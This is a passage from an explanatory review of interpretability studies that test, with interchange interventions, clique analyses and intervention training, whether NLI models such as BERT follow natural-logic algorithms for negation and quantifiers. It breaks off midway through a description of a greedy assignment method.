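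The gap closed once She and colleagues added ScoNe's own training examples. DeBERTa then scored 100 per cent on all six versions, again with new words in the test. They also described two algorithms that solve the full task. One stores whether each negation applies to the word, and the other counts the negations that apply. They proposed interchange interventions to find out which algorithm a successful model uses, but left the experiment to future work.

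InstructGPT had the opposite weakness. It did worst when exactly one negation applied, as we'd expect from a model that often ignores negation. In a separate test, it correctly finished 92 to 95 per cent of short stories whose sensible endings depended on a negation. So it could handle negation in some settings, and the NLI format was part of its difficulty.

### Monotonicity in other NLI models

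Rozanova's group later studied monotonicity in other BERT-like models in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024). They changed the input sentences instead of the internal vectors, replacing either the two differing words or the sentence around them. Half of their comparisons used replacements that should change the label, and the other half used replacements that shouldn't. A good model would always change its answer in the first case and never in the second.

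When a word was replaced, a small BERT trained on SNLI changed its answer 35.0 per cent of the time when it should have and 34.1 per cent when it shouldn't have. For RoBERTa-large, a larger model related to BERT and trained on MNLI, the figures were 61.3 and 34.3 per cent. But the larger models trained only on general benchmarks often kept their answer when a new surrounding sentence reversed the entailment. RoBERTa-large changed its answer about as often after these changes as after irrelevant ones. MoNLI had exposed the same failure in 2020, and models with high benchmark scores still had it.

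Further training on HELP, a collection of examples about monotonicity, made RoBERTa-large much more responsive to the surrounding sentence. The model's reaction to new word pairs also improved, to 75.4 per cent when the label should change and 27.6 per cent when it shouldn't. But its accuracy on MNLI, scored only as entailment or non-entailment, fell from 94.1 to 66.8 per cent. The 2020 BERT had lost almost no accuracy on SNLI, perhaps because Geiger and colleagues had chosen the amount of further training to protect that score.

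These experiments show which features of a sentence affect the answer, but not where a model represents them. In an earlier study, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) removed from the models' final CLS vector every direction from which a linear probe could read the word relation or the monotonicity of the sentence. In a RoBERTa model trained on HELP, accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent even when they removed both features together.

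This result doesn't establish that the model used neither feature, because removing the directions that carry the entailment label itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The method evidently left a lot of relevant information behind. A reverse test kept only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly with the directions for the word relation, but the directions for monotonicity did little better than random ones. This is modest evidence that the word relation matters. It is hard to compare with the swaps, though, because it comes from the final CLS vector, which BERT and its relatives compute after all the reasoning, when only the label is still needed.

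### Negation in newer language models

Language models that generate text have also had trouble with negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models could be even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, unless they had been trained to follow instructions.

Two studies from 2026 examined how such models process negation internally. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the correct word to a wrong one in only 45 to 58 per cent of negated prompts, against 92 to 97 per cent of positive ones. Adding the negation still shifted their preference in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time, so the models had processed the "not",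 but something later outweighed it.

Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that are usually associated with the concept, such as "bird" after "cannot fly". When they stopped those layers from gathering information from earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also examined how two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, carry out the part of negation processing that works. Attention first carries "not" to the word it negates. The middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes words such as "solid". INFER instead compares the two words first and then applies the negation. A network could solve MoNLI perfectly by building representations of "not tree" and "not elm" and comparing them, without ever storing the relation between "tree" and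 "elm". Zhou and colleagues did not study NLI, so whether any model solves it this way is an open question.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied NLI in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or impossible to determine. Their high-level model first checks whether the statement and the claim describe the same event. If they don't, the answer is impossible to determine. If they do, the model checks whether both are affirmative or both negative. The answer is true if they match and false if they don't.

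Three of seven open models scored above 85 per cent on all the behavioural tests. Doan and colleagues examined two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without training them on the task. They used distributed alignment search to find a set of directions for each variable and swapped only the part of the vector along those directions. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. They also addressed rival interpretations more directly than the 2020 study had, by designing several kinds of swap for each variable and reporting the lowest score among them. In some of these swaps, copying the source's answer would give the wrong result.

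At the last word of the claim, the lowest scores for whether the events match were 88 per cent in Phi-4 Mini and 91 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The lowest scores for whether the sentences are both affirmative or both negative were above 99 per cent in both models. The directions for this agreement came from sentences with "did not", but they worked almost as well for "never" and "failed to", and fairly well on a selected set of ordinary MNLI sentences.

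But the variable with the best score is also the hardest to interpret. When the events match, agreement and the answer "true" always go together, so the directions may simply encode the model's decision. They also behaved differently when the source came from a pair of sentences about different events. Swapping in such a source with the same agreement value as the base should have left the base's answer unchanged, but it did so in at most 13.5 per cent of cases.

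Doan and colleagues did not test word-level entailment. They count two events as matching only if the subject, verb and object are identical, so their task never requires inferring that a pug is a dog. Given "No one visited PlaceA", their high-level model would label the claim "John visited PlaceA" as undetermined, although it is false.

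## BERT and an LSTM on sentences with several quantifiers

INFER has only one intermediate variable. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues turned to a task whose algorithm has more than a dozen intermediate variables, because several logical words interact in each sentence. They used Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a dataset that Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*.

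### The MQNLI dataset

Every MQNLI sentence comes from a template with nine slots: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". The negation slot contains "does not" or is empty, and the adjectives and adverb are also optional. A placeholder symbol fills any empty slot, so the object's adjective, for example, has a position in the input even when it is omitted. With 100 words for each of the other categories, the template allows more than 10²⁶ pairs of premise and hypothesis.

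The vocabulary is easy on purpose. Two different words in the same slot are always unrelated, so the task never depends on facts such as a pug being a dog. All the difficulty comes from the quantifiers, the negation and the optional modifiers.

The algorithm for this task is a version of natural logic, a theory by Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning. It finds the relation between two sentences by first finding the relations between their parts. There are seven possible relations:

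| Relation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | both apply to the same things |
| Entailment | crow, bird | the first is narrower |
| Reverse entailment | bird, crow | the first is broader |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | exactly one applies to anything |
| Alternation | cat, dog | never both, possibly neither |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | at least one, possibly both |
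| Independence | hungry, hippo | none of the above |

For each pair of logical words, such as "no" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis, a table gives the relation between the larger phrases, given the relation between the smaller ones. Geiger and colleagues had to extend the original theory because, under it, "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" would have been independent, although exactly one of them is always true.

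### One example, step by step

Take the premise "every baker eats no bread" and the hypothesis "no angry baker eats some stale bread". The algorithm works its way up a tree:

1. "Baker" is broader than "angry baker", so the subject noun phrases stand in reverse entailment.
2. "Bread" is broader than "stale bread", so the object noun phrases do too.
3. The verbs are the same, which is equivalence.
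4. Nobody can both eat no bread and eat some stale bread, but someone who eats only fresh bread does neither. The relation between "eats no bread" and "eats some stale bread" is therefore alternation.
5. Neither sentence contains "does not", so that relation stays as it is.
6. If every baker eats no bread, then no angry baker eats stale bread. The premise entails the hypothesis.

Step 4 doesn't need the word "bread". It uses only the relations from steps 2 and 3 and the two quantifiers.

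Now suppose we intervene on the result of step 2, using a source whose object noun phrases are "odd idea" and "idea". The relation changes from reverse entailment to entailment, as if the base had "stale bread" in the premise and "bread" in the hypothesis. In step 4, everyone now either eats no stale bread or eats some bread, and someone who eats only fresh bread does both, so the relation is cover. At the top, the algorithm is in effect comparing "every baker eats no stale bread" with "no angry baker eats some bread". Both are true if nobody eats bread, but only the first is true if an angry baker eats a fresh loaf. The answer changes from entailment to neutral, which makes this an impactful pair. (In the 2021 paper's own example of such a swap, the text gives the new relation as entailment where it should be reverse entailment.)

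### A hard but fair test

A model can't be expected to learn a rule that its training data don't determine. Geiger and colleagues therefore called a training set fair if a simple symbolic learner could solve the whole task from it. This learner is given the shape of the tree. At each node, it stores the output for each combination of inputs, so every combination must appear in the training set at least once. In the hardest version of MQNLI, the pool of training examples only just meets this requirement. They drew 500,000 training examples from the pool and 10,000 test examples from outside it. They also balanced the three labels, because otherwise about 98 per cent of the pairs would have been neutral.

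The table combines the results from 2019 with those for the two networks that Geiger and colleagues added in 2021.

| Network | Year | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CBoW (averages word vectors) | 2019 | 54.0% |
| TreeNN (builds a tree for each sentence) | 2019 | 53.7% |
| LSTM encoder | 2019 | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 2019 | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN (one tree for both sentences) | 2019 | 80.2% |
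| CompTreeNTN (same tree, richer combining step) | 2019 | 90.3% |
| BiLSTM | 2021 | 46.3% |
| BERT | 2021 | 88.5% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network. The two CompTree networks have the algorithm's tree built into their structure and combine the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues compared BERT only with the weaker CompTree network, whose score of 80.2 per cent they described as an idealised upper bound. BERT beat that score, but the 2019 paper had already reported 90.3 per cent for the stronger one.

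Even so, BERT was the first general-purpose network to do well on this test. In 2019 the researchers had blamed the standard networks' failures on architecture. Most of those networks compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the sentences, whereas natural logic compares matching phrases from the start. BERT can combine information from both sentences in every layer, so it could in principle learn to compare matching phrases too.

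### Training on phrase pairs

The symbolic learner needs a label at every node of the tree, so Geiger and colleagues also gave the networks these labels. For each pair of sentences in training, they added 11 pairs of matching phrases, each with its correct relation. In the baker example, one of these pairs would be "bread" and "stale bread", labeled "reverse entailment". The phrases kept their usual positions in BERT's input while a mask hid the other words.

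Without the phrase pairs, BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.5 to 54.5 per cent, about the same as that of a model that averages word vectors. In 2019, all the networks had also failed on the hardest version when trained without phrase labels.

The interchange interventions test for the same relations that BERT had learned to output in training, so success can't show that BERT discovers the tree by itself from labelled sentences. But the phrase training doesn't guarantee success either. It rewards BERT only for giving the right relation as its final output when it sees just the two phrases. BERT could learn this and still process whole sentences without storing the relation or using it for the answer. The BiLSTM was trained on the same kind of phrase pairs, and the interventions found very little sign of these relations in it.

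Geiger and colleagues didn't report results from the same swaps on the BERT trained without phrase pairs as a control, so we don't know how much of the structure they found in BERT comes from the phrase labels.

### Testing one variable at a time

Each intermediate variable in the tree was tested separately, using a smaller high-level model that contains only the words, that variable and the final answer. The model for the object noun phrases, for instance, computes their relation from the two object adjectives and the two object nouns, then computes the answer from this relation and the contents of the other 14 slots.

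Each of these models is a separate hypothesis, so the results don't show whether BERT combines the variables in the order of the tree. BERT could pass the tests for both the object noun phrases and the larger phrases that contain them without using its result for the noun phrases to compute its result for the larger phrases. It could also pass each test on different examples.

Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran the swaps on every pair. They tried locations above the variable's words and above the CLS and separator tokens, in every layer except the last. For each location, they recorded the size of the largest clique. The table gives the best result for each variable, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

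| Relation between the two sentences' | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Subject adjectives | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Adverbs | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Verbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Verbs with their adverbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Object quantifiers | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
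| Object nouns | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Everything after the subject | 11.8% | 0.9% |

The paper names 14 variables, but its results table omits one, the relation between the verbs together with their objects (step 4 in the baker example). Results for that variable appear only as heatmaps in the appendix.

The best result by far is for the object noun phrases, using the layer 4 vector above the premise's object adjective, or above the placeholder if there is no adjective. On 383 of the 1,000 examples, every swap of this vector gave the answer the algorithm predicts.

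The other results are much weaker and don't follow the tree closely. Subject and object noun phrases have the same structure, and the algorithm handles them the same way, but the largest clique for subject noun phrases contains only 67 examples. BERT may well store the relation for subject noun phrases across several vectors, which these swaps would miss, or it may solve this part of the task differently.

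BERT scores higher than the BiLSTM on every variable. The BiLSTM's wrong answers can't directly explain this, because the sample contains only examples that each network labelled correctly. But the BiLSTM reached 99.4 per cent accuracy in training and did badly on new examples, so it had probably memorised a great deal of its training data. It also started from random weights, whereas BERT had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The comparison can't separate the effect of this earlier training from that of BERT's architecture.

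### Rival hypotheses

Geiger and colleagues tested 22 variants of the object noun phrase model, because a clique of 383 examples would be less impressive if many other high-level models did equally well. The original model's variable depends on four words, the adjective and noun in each sentence's object. They made each variant by removing one or two of these words or adding one word from elsewhere in the sentences.

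Swapping such a variable effectively takes the words it depends on from the source and all the others from the base. For example, if we remove the hypothesis's object noun from the variable's inputs, the high-level model predicts the label for a sentence pair with that noun from the base and the other three object words from the source.

| Change to the variable | Largest clique |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
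| Add the premise's subject noun | 37.2% |
| Add the premise's verb | 35.6% |
| Add the hypothesis's negation | 34.4% |
| Remove the premise's object noun | 33.8% |
| Remove the hypothesis's object noun | 31.9% |
| Remove the premise's object adjective | 15.8% |
| Remove both object nouns | 14.1% |
| Add the hypothesis's subject noun | 12.0% |
| Remove both object adjectives | 8.8% |

No variant scored higher than the original model, and Geiger and colleagues took this as further support for it. Eleven of the 22 variants fell to between 8.8 and 16.2 per cent. These include the variants without one or both object adjectives, so the swaps are fairly good evidence against those hypotheses.

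But ten variants stayed above 30 per cent, and the closest one was only 11 examples behind the original model. The researchers used one sample of 1,000 examples and one trained BERT, chosen from several training runs for its accuracy. They didn't report how much clique sizes vary between samples or training runs, so a difference of 11 examples is hard to interpret.

The pattern of scores also casts doubt on whether BERT stores the relation between the object noun phrases at this location. If it did, separating the nouns should produce some of the lowest scores. But the six variants that take one object noun from the source and the other from the base scored between 31.6 and 33.8 per cent, while the four that remove words but keep the nouns together, or remove both nouns, scored at most 15.8 per cent.

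One possible explanation is that these six variants are too easy to satisfy. With 100 nouns to choose from, a noun from one example rarely matches a noun from another, so almost every swap leaves the two objects unrelated and makes the predicted answer neutral. About a third of MQNLI's examples are neutral before any swap, and many of them stay neutral whatever happens to the object, because their subjects or verbs are unrelated. Such examples could form most of a clique even if BERT doesn't use the location as the variant describes.

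The same examples could also make up a large part of the original model's 383, but Geiger and colleagues didn't report how many of those are neutral. Under this explanation, adding the hypothesis's subject noun should also make almost every prediction neutral, but that variant scored only 12.0 per cent. Some rows in the paper's table may be mislabelled, since the hypothesis's object quantifier appears twice with different scores.

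Even a clear win over all 22 variants wouldn't show how the location stores the four object words. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, on the 383 examples, BERT combines these words into a representation of the relation. But separate copies of the words would pass the same swap tests, as separate copies of *x* and *y* do in the adding network.

### Probes on the same locations

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes at the locations they had tested with swaps, using 12,800 randomly chosen training examples and leaving out those that BERT got wrong. There are four possible relations between the object noun phrases, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. The probes detected the relation at nearly every location, but the swaps had high success rates at only a few.

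Selectivity, the probe's accuracy minus its score on random labels, didn't help to narrow down the location. This is partly because the random labels were either too hard or too easy to learn:

- **Phrases.** There are so many different pairs of phrases that a probe can hardly learn random labels for them. Its score on these stays close to guessing, so selectivity shows almost the same pattern as accuracy.
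- **Quantifiers and negation.** There are so few pairs that a probe can easily memorise random labels. Selectivity is therefore close to zero, however well the probe reads the real relation.
- **Single nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.** Accuracy is close to 100 per cent everywhere except above the CLS and separator tokens, but selectivity is high only in the last few layers. The researchers suggested that the lower layers contain more information about which words are present, which helps the probe memorise random labels.

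The swaps are clearly better at finding locations that affect BERT's answer in the predicted way, but a location where they fail may still matter. If BERT stores copies of a relation above several words, replacing one copy may not change the answer, so the heatmap will show little there even though BERT uses the relation.

### Training a network to pass the test

The 2021 results showed that BERT had only part of the algorithm's structure. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of training a network to have the rest. Their method, interchange intervention training, uses the swaps as training examples.

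For each base *b* and source *s*, the high-level model *C* supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. In the notation from earlier, with *θ* for the network's weights, the training minimises

Σ Loss( *C*[*V* ← *s*](*b*), *N*θ[*L* ← *s*](*b*) )

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's answer. An ordinary training step follows the error back through one run of the network. Here the error reaches the swapped vector and then continues back through the source's run, because that is where the vector came from. It also goes back through the rest of the base's run. The weights below the swapped location therefore receive two corrections.

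The researchers illustrated this with a tiny network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and two hidden units:

- *h1* = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- *h2* = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network outputs "true" if *h1* + *h2* is greater than 1. Two true inputs give 1.05 and every other combination gives less than 1, so its output is always correct. The hypothesis is that *h1* stands for the first input and *h2* for the second.

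Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), and we swap *h1*. The algorithm now has "true" for both inputs and returns "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base and gets 0.95, so it returns "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 16 for each hidden unit, six fail in this way, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 per cent. A single training step on one of the failed swaps changed the weights slightly, after which all 32 succeeded.

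If the loss reaches zero, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. No term in the sum can be negative, so a loss of zero means that every term is zero, and the network then gives the algorithm's answer after every swap. The reverse isn't true, since a network can give the right answer every time while its output scores are still some distance from their targets, as the small network does after its training step.

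### Interchange intervention training on MQNLI

For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues chose the variable missing from the 2021 results table, which is the relation between the verbs together with their objects. They paired it with the vector above the premise's verb and trained separate versions of BERT for layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Training used a million pairs, with 20 sources for each of 50,000 bases, and they tried to make half of each base's pairs impactful. This time they didn't train BERT on separate phrase pairs.

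The researchers compared this training with two other ways of using the same algorithm. In multi-task training, a linear classifier predicted the relation from the chosen vector, and its errors were also used to adjust BERT's weights. In data augmentation, they replaced the verb phrases in one example's text with those from another and used the algorithm to label the result.

With interchange intervention training at layer 6 or later, both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy came close to 100 per cent on the evaluation examples. Training at earlier layers gave lower accuracy, perhaps because BERT needs more layers to combine the verb with its object. Adding the multi-task objective produced the best models from layer 6 onwards.

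Data augmentation also gave consistently excellent ordinary accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy. As in the "and" example, but with a network of realistic size, the network answers correctly but doesn't respond to the swaps as the algorithm does. Geiger and colleagues concluded that interchange intervention training is necessary for a solution that people can interpret.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they measured the swaps only at locations chosen in advance. Data augmentation doesn't train BERT to store the relation above the premise's verb, so BERT may store it somewhere else. In 2021 the group had searched many locations before deciding how well a network matched the algorithm.

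The gain in ordinary accuracy after interchange intervention training also isn't strong evidence that the internal structure itself makes BERT generalise better. When we swap the relation between the verb phrases, the algorithm's answer is the label for the base sentence pair with the source's verb phrases in it. Data augmentation writes out that new pair, while interchange intervention training gives BERT the same label without the text. Both can therefore supply combinations that the hard version of MQNLI leaves out of training. The researchers acknowledged that data augmentation removes the problem of generalising to new combinations.

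A second task in the same paper shows more clearly where the gains come from. Each image contains four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images include certain digits in positions where they never appear in training.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange intervention accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
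| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |

For these results, the researchers allowed swaps between different positions, so the vector for a digit in the top right could replace the one for a digit in the bottom left. When they allowed swaps only within the same position, test accuracy fell to 0.09 per cent, although interchange intervention accuracy on the training images was still 99.5 per cent. So a network can match the algorithm almost perfectly on the kind of images it trained on and still fail almost completely on new ones. The training apparently helped because it put digits into positions where the network had never seen them.

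The third task was to turn a command such as "walk to the small red circle" into a series of moves on a grid. Interchange intervention training raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of size and shape from 41.7 to 65.7 per cent, and to 74.8 per cent when combined with multi-task training. When the target lay in a direction that never occurred in training, the combined method reached only 14.7 per cent. Performance also depended heavily on which part of the network the researchers paired with each variable.

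## Measuring partial success by subsets of examples

In both NLI studies, BERT gave the predicted answer after some swaps but not others, and the researchers described this partial success more cautiously as they revised their papers. In *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, the preprint of the entailment and negation study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) concluded that BERT "embeds modular, general theories of lexical entailment relations". They used the words "partially embed" in the published title. The 2021 paper's first abstract described BERT as realising "the approximate causal structure" of the natural logic algorithm, which the final abstract changed to "parts of" that structure.

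The preprint also argued that networks need modular internal structure to pass hard generalisation tests. The published version replaced one of the compared networks with CBOW and a BiLSTM. CBOW's success on the held-out negated examples counts against that argument, because CBOW ignores word order.

Some of the strong wording remained. In the final 2021 abstract, they concluded that BERT's vectors "encode the compositional structure of MQNLI", although they had tested each variable separately. A later Stanford AI Lab blog post, *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, presents the 2020 study as explaining why such models "achieve robust compositional generalization", without the word "partially".

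### A graph of successful swaps

The group measured partial success by the size of a clique in a graph of examples, where an edge joins two examples if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Here is an invented graph of six MoNLI examples, all without negation. If two examples aren't joined, both swaps between them failed.

| Example | Premise word → hypothesis word | Word relation | Joined to |
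|---|---|---|---|
| A | pug → dog | narrower | B, C, D, E |
| B | elm → tree | narrower | A, C, D |
| C | rose → flower | narrower | A, B, D |
| D | dog → poodle | broader | A, B, C, E, F |
| E | tree → oak | broader | A, D, F |
| F | flower → tulip | broader | D, E |

A, B, C and D are all joined to one another, so they form a clique. For these four examples, INFER correctly predicts the network's answer after every swap. The graph has no clique of five, because each member would need at least four edges and only A and D have that many.

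INFER's answer changes whenever the two examples have different word relations. Four of the ten edges are therefore impactful: A–D, A–E, B–D and C–D. D, E and F also form a clique, but none of its edges are impactful, so the network could pass every swap in the clique without using the location.

### Searching for a large clique

Finding the largest clique in a graph is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every graph. In 2020 Geiger and colleagues used a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never reverses it:

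1. Choose a number α.
2. Remove the node with the fewest impactful edges, and repeat until every remaining node has at least α of them.
3. Remove the node with the fewest edges of any kind, and repeat until the remaining nodes form a clique.

They tried values of α from 1 to 10 and kept the best results. (In their own description, step 2 ends when some node has "less than α" impactful edges. That would usually end it immediately, so they presumably meant "at least α".)

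In the invented graph with α = 1, step 2 removes F, which has no impactful edges. E then has two edges, fewer than any other remaining node, so step 3 removes it, leaving A, B, C and D.

The algorithm can miss larger cliques. Suppose a graph contains a clique of four, with no edges to the rest, and eight other examples in two groups of four. Each of the eight is joined to all four examples in the opposite group but to none in its own. The members of the clique have three edges each, and the other eight have four. If step 2 removes nothing, step 3 discards the whole clique first and eventually ends with a single pair.

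Whatever the algorithm finds is still a real clique. This is easy to check because the researchers already knew the result of every swap, and a clique of 98 examples has only 4,753 edges. The sizes they reported are therefore lower bounds on the size of the largest clique.

In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues didn't describe how they searched for the largest cliques. They reported the sizes of the cliques but not which examples were in them.

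### Why they chose cliques

Geiger and colleagues pointed out that within a clique, the abstraction relation "holds with full force". If we treat the clique as the whole dataset, every swap succeeds, so their proof about complete success applies. Counting successful swaps would have been much easier, but they had no comparable theory for that count.

They also required each clique to have at least one impactful edge, to make sure the network uses the location. In MoNLI, a clique must therefore contain both "narrower" and "broader" examples.

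### How large a clique could arise by chance

To judge the clique of 98 examples, Geiger and colleagues compared it with cliques in a random graph that has the same number of nodes and joins any two of them with a probability of one half. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* examples from *n*, and each choice contains C(*k*, 2) pairs, all of which must be joined. The expected number of cliques of size *k* is therefore

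C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(−C(*k*, 2))

For MoNLI's 2,678 examples, this gives:

| Clique size | Expected number |
|---|---|
| 17 | about 575 |
| 18 | about 0.65 |
| 19 | about 0.0003 |
| 20 | about 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 21 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

The largest clique in such a graph would typically have 17 or 18 members, so a clique of 98 is far larger than this kind of chance would produce.

In one respect, the comparison overstates what chance would produce. If BERT answered at random after each swap, the swap would succeed half the time in each order, and both orders would succeed only a quarter of the time. With an edge probability of one quarter, the largest clique would have about ten members.

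In another respect, the formula's estimate is too low, because it assumes that the edges are independent. MoNLI repeats many words, and "person" alone is the narrower word in 198 of the negated training examples. If a swap succeeds with one of these examples, it will probably succeed with many of the others, and such clustered successes tend to produce larger cliques.

### A location that does nothing

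The random graph represents a location where swaps scramble the answer. But many locations in a network may have little effect on the answer, and these produce much larger cliques.

Suppose BERT answers every MoNLI example correctly and swaps at some location never change its answers. A swap then succeeds whenever the two examples have the same word relation. Each replacement in MoNLI produced one "narrower" and one "broader" example, so there are 1,339 of each. Half of the 7,171,684 ordered pairs therefore succeed, and the graph splits into two cliques of 1,339 examples. Each clique is more than 13 times as large as the largest one actually found in BERT.

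Neither clique has an impactful edge, so the requirement rules out both. But an experimenter who compared them only with the random graph would consider them overwhelming evidence that BERT follows INFER.

### One impactful edge is a weak requirement

If a MoNLI clique has any impactful edges, it has many, because every "narrower" example is joined to every "broader" one. Such a clique with 98 examples has at least 97 impactful edges, when only one example differs from the rest, and at most 2,401, when the two relations are equally common.

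At the lower end, the evidence would be weak. The other 4,656 edges would require only that BERT's answer stay the same, so the clique's impactful edges would all depend on a single example. Geiger and colleagues diagrammed the word pairs in the largest clique, but said only that there were many impactful edges.

In MQNLI the requirement can be even weaker, because in many examples the answer is neutral whatever the relation between the objects. Consider 300 examples of this kind that all have the same object relation. We can add two more examples:

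- **Q** has the same object relation as the 300, but its answer depends on that relation.
- **P** has a different object relation, but its answer is always neutral.

These 302 examples allow 90,902 swaps between different examples. Only one of them, from P into Q, can change the algorithm's answer. A network in which the location has almost no effect could get that swap right and produce a clique of 302.

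We can't tell from the size of a clique alone whether it looks like this. We'd also need to know how many of its swaps are impactful and how evenly those are spread over the examples.

### Choosing the examples afterwards

Geiger and colleagues chose each clique after seeing the results of the swaps, so selection partly explains why every swap within it succeeds. The random graph is an extreme case. It probably contains a clique of 17 examples, within which every swap succeeds. But a new example would have to be connected to all 17 members to join the clique, which has a chance of only 1 in 131,072, and the clique gives no information about which new examples will work.

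If a clique reflects something real about BERT, we should be able to describe its members and predict which new examples belong with them. Geiger and colleagues began to describe the members by noting how few different narrower words the 98 examples contain, but they didn't test a prediction about examples outside the clique. The 2021 study didn't include such a test either, although the researchers could have drawn a second sample of 1,000 examples from MQNLI.

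*Input swap graphs*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, found groups of inputs that are easier to describe. It applied a similar graph to GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to end a sentence with the right person's name. For one attention head, the inputs fell into clear clusters, each corresponding to one name. This suggests that a new sentence should belong to the cluster for the name that correctly completes it. The analysis looked for clusters rather than cliques, so a group could include a few failed swaps.

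### From cliques to interchange intervention accuracy

The heatmaps in Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper already showed the share of impactful swaps that succeeded at each location. By their 2022 training experiments, the group's main measure was interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of all tested swaps that succeed. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) called the clique measure too rigid because a single failed swap counts as total failure.

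The two measures can disagree about which network fits an algorithm better. Suppose two networks are each tested on ten examples, with 90 swaps between different examples. In network 1, the examples form five pairs. One of the two swaps within each pair fails, and every other swap succeeds. In network 2, six examples form a clique, and every swap involving any of the other four fails.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
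|---|---|---|
| Successful swaps | 85 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| IIA | 94% | 33% |
| Largest clique | 5 | 6 |

Network 1 has the smaller clique because a clique can contain only one member of each couple. The effect becomes more extreme with more examples. If 1,000 examples formed 500 such couples, only 500 of the 999,000 swaps would fail, but the largest clique would contain half of the examples.

IIA now also has a basis in a more general theory, developed after the early studies. Pîslar and colleagues describe this theory, in which a high-level model can match a network approximately. It requires a way to score how similar the model's and network's results are, a choice of how often to test each intervention, and a way to combine the scores. IIA scores each swap as right or wrong and averages the scores.

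An average IIA can be hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues asked whether an algorithm with an IIA of 70 per cent is mostly right or completely misleading. On MoNLI, a location with no effect gets 50 per cent. If a location reached 70 per cent while passing every swap that isn't impactful, it would succeed on only 40 per cent of the impactful ones. The success rate on impactful swaps is therefore often more informative than IIA over all swaps.

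### Several algorithms for one network

Pîslar and colleagues returned to subsets of examples, but allowed a few failures within each subset and used different algorithms for different subsets. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, much like the imaginary network in the 2021 paper, until it solved every sum. They then used distributed alignment search to test seven simple algorithms at each of its 12 layers. Three keep one number separate, three store the sum of two numbers, and one stores the total.

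Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, they could locate only the total. Between these layers, the algorithms other than the one for the total were only partly accurate. Among the algorithms that store the sum of two numbers, the one for *x* + *y* did best. The researchers attributed this to GPT-2's reading order, since the model can use *x* when it processes *y*, but not *z*, which comes later. The search covered the vectors at all token positions together, so the directions it found for *x* + *y* could also contain separate copies of the two numbers.

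The researchers concluded that, in the middle layers, GPT-2 represents different quantities for different inputs. A combined model assigns an algorithm to each input. In their example, the network adds *x* and *y* first if *x* is at most 3, adds *y* and *z* first if *x* is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once if *x* is larger.

The algorithm that stores only the total is always accurate, because replacing the total replaces the answer, but it doesn't show how the network calculates that total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore called it trivial and measured the strength of a combined model by the share of inputs the model assigns to other algorithms. Stronger models usually have a lower IIA.

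To assign the inputs, they built a graph for each algorithm. An edge has a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does, so the average weight over all pairs is the IIA. They then set a minimum IIA and used another greedy method:

1. For each algorithm, rank the unassigned inputs by their total edge weight.
2. Add inputs in that order for as long as the average weight among them stays at or above the minimum.
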